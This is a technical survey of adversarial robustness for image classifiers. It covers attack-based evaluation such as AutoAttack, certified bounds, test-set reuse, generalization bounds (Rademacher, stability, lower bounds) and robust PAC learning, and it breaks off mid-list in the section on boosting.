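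Suppose an attack finds errors on 3,900 of 10,000 held-out images, counting those that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. A certification method proves that 5,200 other images are safe. The remaining 900 are undecided, so the empirical adversarial risk is between 39% and 48%. With 95% confidence, the population adversarial risk is within 1.4 percentage points of the empirical risk, and therefore between 37.6% and 49.4%.

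With a million images and the same proportions, the sampling margin would fall to 0.14 percentage points. The gap between the attack's lower bound on the risk and the certificate's upper bound would still be nine points, and only a better attack or certificate could narrow it. Without the certificate, the evaluator could conclude only that the risk is at least 37.6%. The attack's 61% robust accuracy would be an optimistic estimate, and the evaluator could not bound how far it exceeds the true value.

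Trying random points in the ball is usually a poor attack. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the probability that a prediction survives a random perturbation as a separate quantity, *probabilistic robustness*. For the threshold at 0, a uniformly random move within the ball causes an error with probability 0.025, a quarter of the adversarial risk. The difference can be much larger in high dimensions. For a linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights, the worst max-norm perturbation changes the score by 96 times the standard deviation of the change that a uniformly random perturbation causes.

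Most evaluations of large networks have relied on attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that networks built for provable guarantees could not yet compete with adversarial training on data like CIFAR-10 at large radii, and worked on improving attacks instead.

### Searching with AutoAttack

Croce and Hein traced many missed errors to the fixed step size and cross-entropy loss used in projected gradient descent, the usual search method. A fixed step size can leave the search stuck well below the highest loss. When a network is almost certain of its prediction, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the search without a direction.

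Multiplying all of a network's scores by the same large number can cause this problem without changing any predictions. In one published CIFAR-10 network, the gradient was zero in almost every coordinate and the search accomplished little. Dividing the scores by a constant made the same search effective.

Croce and Hein's *AutoAttack* combines four searches and counts an example as an error if any of them succeeds. Two are forms of projected gradient descent that reduce the step size when progress slows, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth uses only the network's outputs, so vanishing gradients don't affect it. The evaluator doesn't have to tune any of them for a particular network.

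Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than adapting the step size did. Across 43 networks trained for max-norm robustness, the most successful fixed-step attack with the cross-entropy loss reduced average accuracy to 54.84%. Adapting the step size lowered this to 54.00%, and changing the loss as well lowered it to 48.53%.

Croce and Hein ran the whole suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was more than 10 points lower. An early version of the RobustBench leaderboard, with entries from 2020, lists four published defenses with clean accuracies between 89% and 94% but robust accuracies below 1.5%. Errors this large far exceed any sampling margin for 10,000 images.

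### Errors that attacks still miss

AutoAttack is still the standard tool on RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Croce and Hein proposed it only as a minimal test, and RobustBench also lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each network. In an April 2026 version of one RobustBench leaderboard, this figure is the same as AutoAttack's for 34 of 38 networks and differs by at most 0.11 points for three more. The agreement is encouraging, but the figures also agree when nobody has tried a stronger attack.

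For the remaining network, a small error in the accuracy estimate changed the conclusion. The network adds an operation called MeanSparse to an existing robust network, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.67% to 44.78%. A search that used a different approximation of the gradient reduced accuracy to 42.25%, slightly below 42.66%, the lowest known figure for the original network. The apparent two-point improvement arose because AutoAttack had missed some adversarial examples for the modified network.

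Software can cause much larger errors. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, with the same computing budget for each. Each attack was scored by how close it came to the best result from all the attacks combined, over a range of radii. One of the searches in AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Even a score of 100% would mean only that no other attack in the comparison did better, since the true worst points are unknown.

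Vanishing gradients also still occur. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks trained on voting data that were so confident that their gradients were exactly zero. AutoAttack has a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the scores, but it uses the third-highest score and these networks have only two classes, so the researchers had to modify it.

A weak search that is adequate for one network may also fail on another trained in the same way. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports training runs that differed only in their random seeds. For some of them, a ten-step search gave a much higher robust accuracy than AutoAttack.

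Defenses that use randomness are even harder to test. Some use a generative model to remove a perturbation before classifying the image. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites work showing that evaluations of such defenses overstated robustness because they used faulty gradients and only one random trial per image. The review calls the state of reliable evaluation "contested and evolving".

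### Using a test set more than once

The margin of 1.4 points applies to one classifier. If a researcher tests k classifiers on the same 10,000 examples, adding up the probabilities that each estimate is off by more than t gives a margin of √(ln(40k) / 2n) that holds for all of them at once. This margin is 2.0 points for 100 classifiers and 2.3 for 1,000.

The wider margin is necessary if the researcher reports only the best result. Suppose 100 classifiers all have a population adversarial risk of 50% and their errors are independent. The lowest of their empirical risks will be about 1.25 percentage points below 50% on average. Real classifiers tend to fail on many of the same images, which makes the effect smaller.

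This calculation assumes that the researcher chose all k classifiers before seeing any scores. Usually, people look at a score, change the method and test again, so later classifiers depend on the test set. With 10,000 examples, each score can take 10,001 values, so ten rounds could lead to about 10,001⁹ different final classifiers, even if the researcher follows a fixed rule and sees only the scores. A margin that covers all of them is 6.6 points, or 21 points for 100 rounds. These are worst cases, and the actual error may be far smaller, but the researcher can't confirm that from the test set alone. A fresh sample used once brings the margin back to 1.4 points.

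Training on the test examples is worse than testing on them repeatedly, because the classifier can then adapt to each example and not just to the scores. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) lists overlap between training and test data among the known causes of inflated results in machine learning.

Researchers can also reuse an attack too often. If they keep the defenses that do well against AutoAttack, they may select networks on which AutoAttack happens to fail. Testing on fresh images would not reveal this problem, so RobustBench invites outside researchers to submit attacks designed for particular defenses.

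### Counting the examples that determine the fit

Holding out examples leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when data are scarce. Campi and colleagues showed how to bound the adversarial risk of certain models from the training sample alone. Their main case is a regression model that predicts a band of values instead of a label. For an input x, the band contains every y within γ of w·x + b, and the model errs if the true y falls outside it.

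Training chooses w, b and γ to keep the band narrow and the weights small, with a penalty for each example outside the band. Training can also include a finite number of perturbed copies of each example to make the model more robust. But the adversary may use any point in a region around the example, and that region can contain infinitely many points.

After training, we count the examples that meet at least one of two conditions:

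- Some point in the adversary's region lies outside the band.
- The example, or a perturbed copy used in training, lies exactly on the edge of the band.

The examples that meet the first condition are the empirical adversarial errors. Those on the edge help determine where the band lies, so counting them corrects for how closely the band fits this sample. Deleting an example that meets neither condition would not change the band.

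The count bounds the risk through a leave-one-out argument, in which one of n + 1 examples is left out at random. If the band fitted to the other n fails on that example under attack, the example must be counted in the fit to all n + 1, because deleting an uncounted example leaves the band unchanged and both fits then treat that example identically. The expected adversarial risk is therefore at most the expected count in the fit to all n + 1, divided by n + 1.

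The theorem by Campi and colleagues is stronger because it applies to the band fitted to a particular sample. With probability at least 1 − η, the adversarial risk lies between two limits that depend only on the count s, the sample size n and η. Both limits approach s/n as n grows.

In a simulation with n = 500 and η = 0.0001, an ordinary fit had a count of 24, which puts the adversarial risk between 1.6% and 11%. Training with perturbed copies reduced the count to 7 and the upper limit to 5.5%, with a band 13% wider. At the same confidence, Hoeffding's inequality with 500 additional held-out examples gives a margin of about 10 percentage points in each direction.

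Campi and colleagues applied the same method to 1,350 points from the aircraft data. The count was 108 for the ordinary fit, giving limits of 4.8% and 12.0%, and 14 for the robust fit, giving limits of 0.20% and 2.93%. Estimates from the four other flights fell within these limits, at 7.6% for the ordinary fit and 1.36% for the robust fit. The researchers obtained these estimates by multiplying the ordinary error rates by four, a rough substitute for finding the worst point in each region, so the agreement is only a loose check on the limits.

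The theorem requires the examples to be iid, but their distribution can be unknown. The training problem must be convex, and a fixed rule must choose between equally good solutions. The examples and copies used in training must have zero probability of landing on the edge of any band chosen in advance. In regression, this holds if y has a density for each x. If the copies extend beyond the adversary's region, the count must include every example with a copy outside the band, and the theorem gives only an upper bound.

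The count also depends on finding errors. For a linear band and a norm ball, the distance from each example to the band's edge determines whether the ball fits inside the band. For more complicated models, finding errors can be a hard search problem, and missed errors can make the count and both limits too low.

Most image classifiers do not meet these conditions. Labels take only a few values, which makes the requirement about the edge hard to satisfy, and minimizing the number of classification errors is not a convex problem. Campi and colleagues expect recent work on non-convex problems to extend the result to such classifiers, but they have not proved it.

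## Why training data understate the adversarial risk of a trained classifier

The empirical adversarial risk on the training sample is usually lower than the population adversarial risk, because training selects a classifier that does well on those examples. Campi and colleagues could bound a model's adversarial risk from its own training data because they corrected for this by also counting the examples that determine the fit.

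### Ten training points

In the threshold example with ε = 0.1, every threshold has a population adversarial risk of at least 0.1. But on ten training points, a threshold fixed at 0 in advance has an empirical adversarial risk of zero if none of the points lies within 0.1 of it, which happens with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%.

A learner who sees the points before choosing the threshold can reach zero more often. It needs a gap of more than 0.2 between the largest negative input and the smallest positive one, and this gap does not have to be centred on 0. (A sample with only one label also works.)

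To find the probability of such a gap, join the ends of the interval to form a circle. The point 0 and the ten inputs cut the circle into eleven arcs, and the gap consists of the two arcs that meet at 0. The total length of two neighbouring arcs has the same distribution wherever they lie, so we can look at the first two arcs to the right of 0 instead. Together they are longer than 0.2 if at most one of the ten inputs lies between 0 and 0.2, which has probability

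0.9^10 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 = 0.9^10 + 0.9^9 ≈ 74%.

So in about three quarters of samples, the learner can find a threshold with a perfect score on the training data even though its population adversarial risk is at least 10%. The learner can also choose a worse threshold than 0. If it picks the midpoint between the nearest inputs with opposite labels, the threshold falls outside the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 in about 35% of samples, and in those samples its population adversarial risk is above 10%.

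Without an adversary, this bias does not arise here, because the lowest clean risk is zero both on every sample and on the population.

With an adversary, the lowest risk over all classifiers has the same bias, as we saw earlier, and so does the lowest risk within any restricted class:

E[ min over f of the empirical adversarial risk ] ≤ min over f of the population adversarial risk.

A robust empirical risk minimizer (RERM) is a classifier with the lowest empirical adversarial risk in the class. Its empirical adversarial risk is the minimum on the left, and its population adversarial risk is at least the minimum on the right, so its robust generalization gap is nonnegative on average. The inequality does not determine how large the gap is.

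### What a perfect fit guarantees

If a classifier has zero empirical adversarial risk under the 0-1 loss, it predicts yᵢ everywhere in the ball of radius ε around each training input xᵢ. It therefore correctly classifies any new input in that ball with label yᵢ, so clean errors can occur only on inputs farther than ε from every training input with the same label.

This guarantee covers clean errors only. A new input near the edge of a training ball may be correct itself, but the adversary can push it out of the ball. To protect new inputs, we have to train with a larger radius. If the classifier makes no errors within r + ε of any training input, take a new input within r of a training input with the same label. Wherever the adversary moves it, it stays within r + ε of that training input, so the prediction stays correct. This gives

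population adversarial risk at radius ε ≤ probability that no training input with the same label lies within r.

In the threshold example with ten points and r = 0.1, the training points cover about 63% of the population on average. But the learner has to fit the sample at radius 0.2, which requires a gap of more than 0.4 between the two classes. Such a gap occurs with probability 38%, compared with 74% for the gap needed at radius 0.1.

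In high dimensions, the covered share is tiny. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes allow a perfect fit up to a radius of about 0.106. With ε = 8/255, this leaves r = 0.075, so the cube covered around each training image has sides of about 0.15. If inputs were uniformly distributed on the 3,072-dimensional unit cube, each small cube would hold at most 0.15^3072 of the probability, and all 50,000 together would hold less than 10^−2500.

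Photographs are far from uniform and may occupy a region with many fewer dimensions. But even in ten dimensions, 50,000 such cubes cover less than 0.03% of a unit cube. Covering all of it would take at least 180 million examples, and halving r would multiply that number by about a thousand.

A classifier can be correct on inputs outside the covered region. Networks classify most new photographs correctly, presumably because they learn patterns that extend well beyond the balls around the training points. The covering argument cannot establish this accuracy, because it applies equally to the nearest-neighbour rule trained on random labels. A better guarantee must use some property of the classifiers that training can produce.

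### Bounding the gap for a whole class

One such approach is *uniform convergence*, which requires the empirical and population adversarial risks to be close for every classifier in a class at once. The gap is then small for the trained classifier, however the learner used the sample to choose it. For a finite class, we can bound the probability that any classifier has a large gap by adding up the probabilities for the individual classifiers, as in the calculation for reused test sets. An infinite class needs a measure of size other than the number of classifiers.

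Rademacher complexity is one such measure. Attach a random sign sᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, to each example, and write ℓ̃_f for the adversarial loss of f. The complexity of the adversarial losses is

ℜ = E[ max over f of (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ ℓ̃_f(xᵢ, yᵢ) ].

Rademacher complexity is high if, for most assignments of signs to the training examples, some classifier has high losses on the examples marked +1 and low losses on those marked −1.

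The signs come from comparing the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. Each training example is paired with one from the second sample, and a random sign determines whether the two are swapped. Swapping them changes nothing on average because both come from the same distribution. This comparison shows that the largest difference between population and empirical risk in the class is at most 2ℜ on average.

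Yin and colleagues state the resulting bound for adversarial losses. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − η, every classifier in the class satisfies

population adversarial risk ≤ empirical adversarial risk + 2ℜ + 3√( ln(2/η) / (2n) ).

With n = 50,000 and η = 0.05, the last term is only 0.018, so the bound's usefulness depends on ℜ. Suppose the class is large enough to produce every possible pattern of errors on the sample. Then for any assignment of signs, some classifier errs on exactly the examples marked +1, which are half of the sample on average. This makes ℜ = 1/2 and 2ℜ = 1, so the bound is at least 1 and gives no information, because a risk never exceeds 1.

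The adversary affects this calculation only through the losses, so we need to know whether taking the maximum over a ball makes the class of losses richer. For the 0-1 loss, one measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples on which the losses can form every pattern of errors.

For thresholds on a line, the perturbation ball does not change the VC dimension. The adversarial loss equals the clean loss after we move positive inputs down by ε and negative inputs up by ε, so the losses cannot form any additional patterns. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) proved in *PAC-learning in the presence of adversaries* that the ball does not raise the VC dimension of linear classifiers in higher dimensions either. A VC bound for these classifiers is of order √(d/n), or about 0.25 for 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 examples, whether the radius is zero or 8/255. As Yin and colleagues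 note, this result cannot explain why low adversarial risk on training data so often fails to carry over to new data.

For other classes, the ball affects how rich the class of losses is. If it covers the whole input space, every classifier that uses both labels has an adversarial loss of 1 on every example, which makes the class of losses simpler. The ball can also make the losses of a simple class so rich that RERM fails, as the next section explains.

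### The dimension factor for linear classifiers

Rademacher complexity can detect effects that the VC dimension misses, because it takes the sizes of the weights and inputs into account. Consider linear classifiers w·x with ‖w‖_p ≤ W. Under a max-norm attack, the lowest margin in the ball is y w·x − ε‖w‖₁. Yin and colleagues compare the complexity of these lowered margins, ℜ_adv, with the complexity of the clean margins, ℜ_clean. With 1/p + 1/q = 1, they prove

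max{ ℜ_clean, c ε W d^(1/q) / √n } ≤ ℜ_adv ≤ ℜ_clean + ε W d^(1/q) / √n,

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. The upper and lower bounds therefore agree up to a constant factor.

The upper bound follows from two facts. First, the adversary subtracts the same amount, ε‖w‖₁, from every margin, so it changes the randomly signed sum of margins by ε‖w‖₁ times the sum of the signs. The sum of the signs is about √n in size, so dividing by n gives ε‖w‖₁/√n. Second, the largest possible ‖w‖₁ for weights with ‖w‖_p ≤ W is W d^(1/q). For Euclidean weights, p = q = 2 and the factor d^(1/q) is √d. For p = 1, the factor is 1 whatever the dimension.

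For images of the size used in CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000, ε = 8/255 and weights of Euclidean length at most 1, the added term is

(8/255) × √3072 / √50,000 ≈ 0.008.

The clean term is at most the length of the longest input divided by √n. An image with every value equal to 1 has length √3072, or about 55.4, so the clean term can be as high as 0.25. If the values have a root mean square of 0.5, it is at most 0.12. The adversary therefore adds only a few percent to the clean term.

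Yin and colleagues stress that the factor √d appears explicitly only in the adversarial case, but the clean term also depends on dimension, because the length of an image grows like √d as we add pixels. The relative size of the two terms therefore depends on how the longest allowed perturbation, with Euclidean length ε√d = 1.74, compares with the length of an input. The added term dominates when the inputs are short compared with the perturbation. For inputs of length 1, for example, the clean term would be 0.0045 and the added term would still be 0.008, but the adversary could then change an input by more than its own length.

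Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images at a time and found that the gap grew with the dimension and that a penalty on ‖w‖₁ could reduce it, both consistent with the theory. For images, however, the ball adds only a few percent to the bound, which is too little to explain why adversarially trained networks have much larger gaps than ordinary ones. The bound compares the two cases for the same weights, and adversarial training may lead to different weights.

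This could happen through the *margin*. To bound an error rate, we use a loss that is 1 at a margin of 0 and falls to 0 at a margin of γ. A smaller γ makes this loss steeper, which magnifies differences between classifiers, so the complexity of the margins has to be divided by γ. The adversary lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, so the learner may have to accept a smaller γ or use larger weights to fit the training data. Either change increases both the clean term and the added term.

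The bound is weak even for linear classifiers. With two classes and a weight vector w of length 1, it can fall below 1 for images of the maximum length only if γ is above 0.52. Because w has length 1, γ is a Euclidean distance, so the training images would have to stay at least this far from the boundary after the attack. For ten classes of equal size, the version by Yin and colleagues has larger constants, and its complexity terms add up to about 16/γ.

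### Networks with many layers

For neural networks, Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the complexity. A layer's *spectral norm* is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. If the product of the spectral norms may be as large as r, the adversarial complexity is at least a constant times

r × ( root mean square length of the inputs / √n + ε√d / √n ).

These are the two terms from the linear case, so the explicit √d again adds only a few percent for ordinary images. A lower bound on ℜ shows only that some classifier in the class would have a large gap, and training may never produce that classifier.

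An upper bound for deep networks took longer to prove because the usual proofs go through the network layer by layer and treat the inputs to each layer as fixed. Under attack, the worst input depends on the weights in all the layers, so changing any layer can change what the first layer receives. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* by comparing two networks at one well-chosen point.

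If network A has a higher adversarial loss than network B on an example, the gap is at most the difference between their ordinary losses at x̄, the worst point in the ball for A. This is because A's ordinary loss at x̄ equals its adversarial loss, while B's ordinary loss there is at most its adversarial loss. Two networks with nearly equal weights have nearly equal ordinary losses at every point, so their adversarial losses are also nearly equal. A finite grid of weights that approximates the ordinary losses of all the networks therefore also approximates their adversarial losses, and the size of this grid gives the bound on ℜ.

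For a network of l layers, at most h units wide, the bound has the order

(B + ε) h √(l log l) × (product of the layers' weight norms) / √n,

where B is the largest input norm and a layer's weight norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This form holds for Euclidean attacks. For max-norm attacks there is an extra factor of √d, and B is the largest pixel value. If pixel values go up to 1, raising ε from 0 to 8/255 increases the bound by 3.1%.

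The full formula gives a loose bound. For a network with 3,072 inputs, 100 hidden units, one output and a weight norm of 1 in each of its two layers, trained on 50,000 images, the bound on the complexity of its scores under a max-norm attack is about 4,550. But this network's score cannot be larger than the length of its input, so no score can exceed about 57, the length of the longest perturbed image. The bound is about 80 times this trivial limit.

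Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound that lacks the factors for width and depth, so these factors may come from the method of proof. That possibility weakens one of their explanations for the large gaps. They compare their adversarial bound with an earlier clean bound and attribute part of the larger gap to constants that training cannot change. One of those constants is the width h, which is absent from the clean bound and may be unnecessary in the adversarial one.

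Their second explanation, larger weights, has some experimental support. For VGG-type networks, they computed the product of the weight norms divided by the margin on the training data. Across 88 trained models, this ratio was consistently higher after adversarial training than after ordinary training. In their main example, VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had a robust gap of 58.9 percentage points, while the ordinary network had a clean gap of 10.5 points.

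The evidence linking large weights to a large gap is correlational. A stronger penalty on the weights narrowed the gap, but it also made the networks fit the training data less well, and at the strongest setting training failed. Xiao and colleagues suspect that networks need large weights to fit the perturbed training images at all, but they have not tested this thoroughly.

Other norms give similar bounds. *S2O* (2026), a paper on a training method that uses statistics of the weights, relies on a 2023 bound that contains the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is at most its weight norm, so this product is no larger, although the bound multiplies it by another sum over the layers. The radius ε again appears only in the sum B + ε. The product still grows exponentially with depth. If each of 19 layers can at most double the length of a vector, the product is 2^19,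 or 524,288.

### Replacing one training example

Bounds for a whole class don't account for how training selects a model from it. *Stability* bounds instead depend on how much the trained model would change if we replaced one training example. If the loss on any input changes by at most β on average, the expected gap is also at most β, because a training example differs from a fresh one only in having been used in training, and replacing it removes that difference.

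In ordinary training, suppose two runs of stochastic gradient descent use the same n examples except for one, and each step uses a single example. If the loss is convex and smooth in the parameters, meaning that its gradient changes gradually, a sufficiently small step on a shared example never moves the two runs further apart. The gap can grow only at steps that use the example that differs, about one in n, so more data makes training more stable.

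The adversarial loss is usually not smooth, even if the ordinary loss is, because a tiny change in the parameters can make the worst point jump. Suppose the model has a single weight w, the training input is 0, and the loss at x′ is −w x′. The worst point is −ε for positive w and +ε for negative w. The adversarial loss is therefore ε|w|, whose slope jumps from −ε to +ε as w passes zero. Two training runs with weights on either side of zero can therefore take different steps on the same example.

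Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, used the size of this jump to bound the gap. Let L be the largest rate at which the loss changes with the parameters, and L_x the largest rate at which its gradient changes with the input. The gradient of the adversarial loss can jump by at most 2L_x ε. For convex losses and T sufficiently small steps of size a, they show that

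expected robust generalization gap ≤ 2L ( L_x ε + L/n ) a T.

The L/n term is the ordinary bound, which shrinks as the sample grows. The term with ε grows with the radius and the length of training, and more data does not reduce it. If the attack used in training misses the worst point, the bound is larger, with up to 3ε in place of ε.

If L = L_x = 1, n = 50,000, ε = 8/255 and a = 0.01, the bound passes 1 after about 1,600 steps, or 3% of the first pass through the data. With ε = 0, reaching 1 would take 2.5 million steps, or 50 passes. The constants for a real network would be different and hard to determine, and its loss isn't convex. Xiao and colleagues have a separate bound for non-convex losses with shrinking step sizes, which also contains an ε term that more data does not reduce.

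The true gap can still shrink as n grows. For linear classifiers with bounded weights, the Rademacher bound goes to zero like 1/√n, whatever the radius. Xiao and colleagues give a lower bound with a part that doesn't depend on n, but it concerns the distance between the parameters of two runs on specially constructed losses, and models with very different parameters can have nearly the same losses. The part with ε may therefore reflect a limit of the method.

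The bound gives a possible reason to stop training early. Longer training reduces the empirical adversarial risk but raises the bound on the gap, so the sum of the two is lowest after a finite number of steps. In experiments with a fixed step size, accuracy on attacked test images fell faster during long training when the perturbation radius was larger, which is consistent with the bound. Averaging the parameters over training halves the bound.

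Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, compare this result with two others for a single pass over the data. Xing and co-authors derived an earlier bound by treating the adversarial loss as an arbitrary non-smooth function. Its main term is of order L²a√T and does not depend on ε, so it stays large even when the adversary can barely change the inputs. But it grows more slowly with T than the ε term in the 2022 bound. After 50,000 steps with the constants above, and ignoring constant factors, the two terms are about 2.2 and 31 respectively, so both exceed 1.

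The third bound, Wang and colleagues' own, depends on the data through the variance of the gradients and the adversarial risk at the start of training. These quantities affect only the part divided by n. The part with ε, which makes the bound uninformative, is the same as before, so knowing more about the data does not improve it.

*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) reports a small experiment with logistic regression, for which the worst perturbation has an exact formula. Ten agents each trained on ten examples and shared their parameters with neighbours. The inputs had 200 coordinates, and 10% of the labels were flipped. As predicted, the robust gap grew with the perturbation radius and the number of steps. The gap was also smaller when all the agents could communicate than when each worked alone, an effect the paper's upper bound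 does not capture because it is the same for every pattern of communication.

### Label noise and steep functions

The bounds so far limit how large the gap can be. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a bound in the other direction, which shows when a gap *must* exist. Their setting is the squared loss with Euclidean perturbations, where the model f outputs a number between −1 and 1 and the label y lies in the same range. The bound depends on two quantities:

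- The label noise σ² is the average variance of y for a given x. No model can have a clean population risk below σ².
- The *Lipschitz constant* L limits how steep f is. Moving the input by a distance of ε changes the output by at most Lε.

Let R be the clean risk of f on the training sample. Under attack, the error on each example grows by at most Lε, so the empirical adversarial risk is at most (√R + Lε)². The population adversarial risk is at least the clean population risk, and therefore at least σ². Subtracting one from the other gives

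robust generalization gap ≥ σ² − (√R + Lε)².

For example, suppose the true labels are −1 and +1 and a random 10% of them are flipped. For a given input, the label has a mean of ±0.8 and a variance of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If a model with L = 1 fits the noisy training labels exactly and ε = 0.1, its gap is at least 0.36 − 0.01 = 0.35. For a steeper model with L = 6, the lower bound is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0, because its empirical adversarial risk may already be as high as the noise variance.

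Most of the gap in this example comes from fitting noise rather than from the adversary, and the gap would be 0.36 at ε = 0. The lower bound falls as ε grows, whereas the measured gaps in the experiments above grew with the radius. If the input determines the label, σ² is zero and the bound is vacuous. The bound therefore cannot explain a large gap on photographs whose labels are almost all correct.

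If a model fits the labels exactly, the lower bound can be positive only when training inputs with opposite labels are far enough apart. If two inputs with labels −1 and +1 are a distance s apart, the model's output must rise by 2 over that distance, so L is at least 2/s. The lower bound is positive only if Lε is less than σ, which is at most 1. Together these conditions require s to be greater than 2ε, so balls of radius ε around inputs with opposite labels cannot touch.

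More and colleagues also show that the perturbation ball adds little to the complexity of a class defined only by its Lipschitz constant. The highest and lowest values of f in the ball around x change no faster with x than f itself does. The adversarial squared loss is the larger of the squared losses at these two values, so its Rademacher complexity is at most twice the bound for the clean loss.

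The complexity of such a class is already very high in many dimensions. The upper bound by More and colleagues shrinks like n^(−1/d). With n = 50,000 examples and d = 3,072 dimensions, n^(−1/d) is 0.996, so the bound is less than half a percent lower than with a single example. They combine upper and lower bounds to show that a function that fits noisy labels must have a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of n^(1/d). For the same n and d, this minimum is 1.004 times an unknown constant, which rules out very little.

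### Bounds that say something about a trained network

A bound on an error rate is informative, or *non-vacuous*, only if it is below 1. The bounds that Xiao and colleagues computed for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 exceed 10^9, which they name as the main limitation of their results. Such bounds shrink like 1/√n, where n is the number of training images, so reducing a bound of 10^9 to 1 would take 10^18 times as many images if the weights and margins stayed the same.

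Comparing vacuous bounds can still suggest what to measure, such as the ratio of the weight norms to the margin. But if two networks have upper bounds of 10^9 and 10^10, either could have the larger gap, and only measurements on new examples can show which one does.

Some bounds on adversarial risk may be non-vacuous for networks with random weights. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues claim such a bound in *Non-vacuous generalization bounds for adversarial risk in stochastic neural networks* (2024), which *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites. A stochastic network draws at least some of its values at random when it makes a prediction, so a bound on its average risk doesn't automatically apply to one network with fixed weights.

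For a fixed network, held-out data remain much more informative. The earlier margin of 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 test images holds at any depth, width or weight norm.

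## Sample sizes that suffice for every distribution

Since a learner doesn't know the distribution its data come from, we would like a sample size that is enough to reach a low adversarial risk on every distribution. We can't get this from held-out data, which we can use only to measure the risk of a network already trained. Until 2026, the best known sample size could be exponentially larger with an adversary than without one. Two preprints from August and September 2026 remove this difference, up to constant factors, for learners that may return a majority vote of several classifiers.

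### Robust PAC learning

*PAC* stands for "probably approximately correct". The learner has a class of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and a *perturbation map*, which gives the set of points to which the adversary may move each input. The ε-ball around the input is one such set, but the results below hold for any perturbation map.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, define two versions of the learner's task, both with a target error α and a failure probability η:

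- In the *realizable* case, some classifier in the class has a population adversarial risk of zero. The learner must return a classifier with a risk of at most α.
- The *agnostic* case drops this assumption. The learner's risk may exceed the lowest risk in the class by at most α.

The class is *robustly PAC learnable* if, for every α and η, a single finite sample size is enough for the learner to succeed with probability at least 1 − η on every distribution the case allows.

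The threshold example with ε = 0.1 belongs to the agnostic case, because no threshold has an adversarial risk below 0.1. With α = 0.05, the learner may return any threshold between −0.2 and 0.2.

Without an adversary, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension v is finite, where v is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. The required sample size is of order v/α in the realizable case and v/α² in the agnostic case, plus a term that depends on η. A learner can come close to these sample sizes by returning any classifier with the lowest clean risk on the sample.

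Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), the natural counterpart of empirical risk minimization under attack, minimizes adversarial risk on the sample. If both the class and its adversarial losses have finite VC dimension, as with linear classifiers, uniform convergence guarantees that RERM succeeds given enough samples. For other classes, RERM can fail at every sample size.

### A class that defeats every proper learner

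To show this, Montasser and colleagues choose m inputs so far apart that their balls don't touch, and label them all +1. For each subset of these inputs, they add one classifier that outputs −1 at one point in the ball around each input in the subset and +1 everywhere else. The points where a classifier outputs −1 are never the inputs themselves, and no two classifiers share one.

For two inputs, x₁ and x₂, this gives four classifiers:

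| Subset | Exceptional points | Adversarial loss at x₁ | Adversarial loss at x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | a, near x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | b, near x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| both | c, near x₁, and c′, near x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The losses form every possible pattern, so their VC dimension is at least m. But the class itself has VC dimension at most 1. Labeling two points in all four ways would require one classifier that outputs −1 at both points and another that outputs −1 only at the first. The first point would then be exceptional for two classifiers, which the construction rules out.

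A construction that makes a proper learner with n examples fail starts with 3n inputs and keeps only the classifiers with exceptional points in exactly n of the balls around them. The distribution is uniform over 2n of the inputs, picked at random. One classifier has all its exceptional points near the n inputs that never occur, so its adversarial risk is zero.

The learner has seen at most n of the 2n inputs in the distribution's support. Every classifier it may return is vulnerable at n inputs, and in the best case it has seen none of these. At least half of the unseen inputs are in the support, so on average at least n/2 of the vulnerable inputs are too. Since the distribution is uniform over 2n inputs, the expected adversarial risk is at least 1/4. For at least one choice of the 2n inputs, the risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

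This class depends on n, so a proper learner might still succeed on it with a larger sample. Montasser and colleagues therefore build one group of classifiers for each n, with separate inputs for each group, and set every classifier to output −1 on the other groups' inputs. The combined class still has a VC dimension of at most 1, but no finite sample size is enough for any proper learner.

An improper learner can solve the same problem by taking a majority vote of any three classifiers in a group. Each point is exceptional for at most one classifier in the group, so the vote outputs +1 throughout every ball and has zero adversarial risk, even though each of the three classifiers may have a risk as high as 1/2.

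The class is artificial, and every classifier in the right group has zero clean risk. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any class of neural networks used in practice has a similar gap between proper and improper learners.

### Boosting over whole balls

The 2019 paper also proves that a finite VC dimension is always enough for an improper learner. In the realizable case, the learner builds a vote that is correct throughout every training ball:

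1. It runs RERM on every subset of the sample of a fixed size of order v, which takes order n^v runs.
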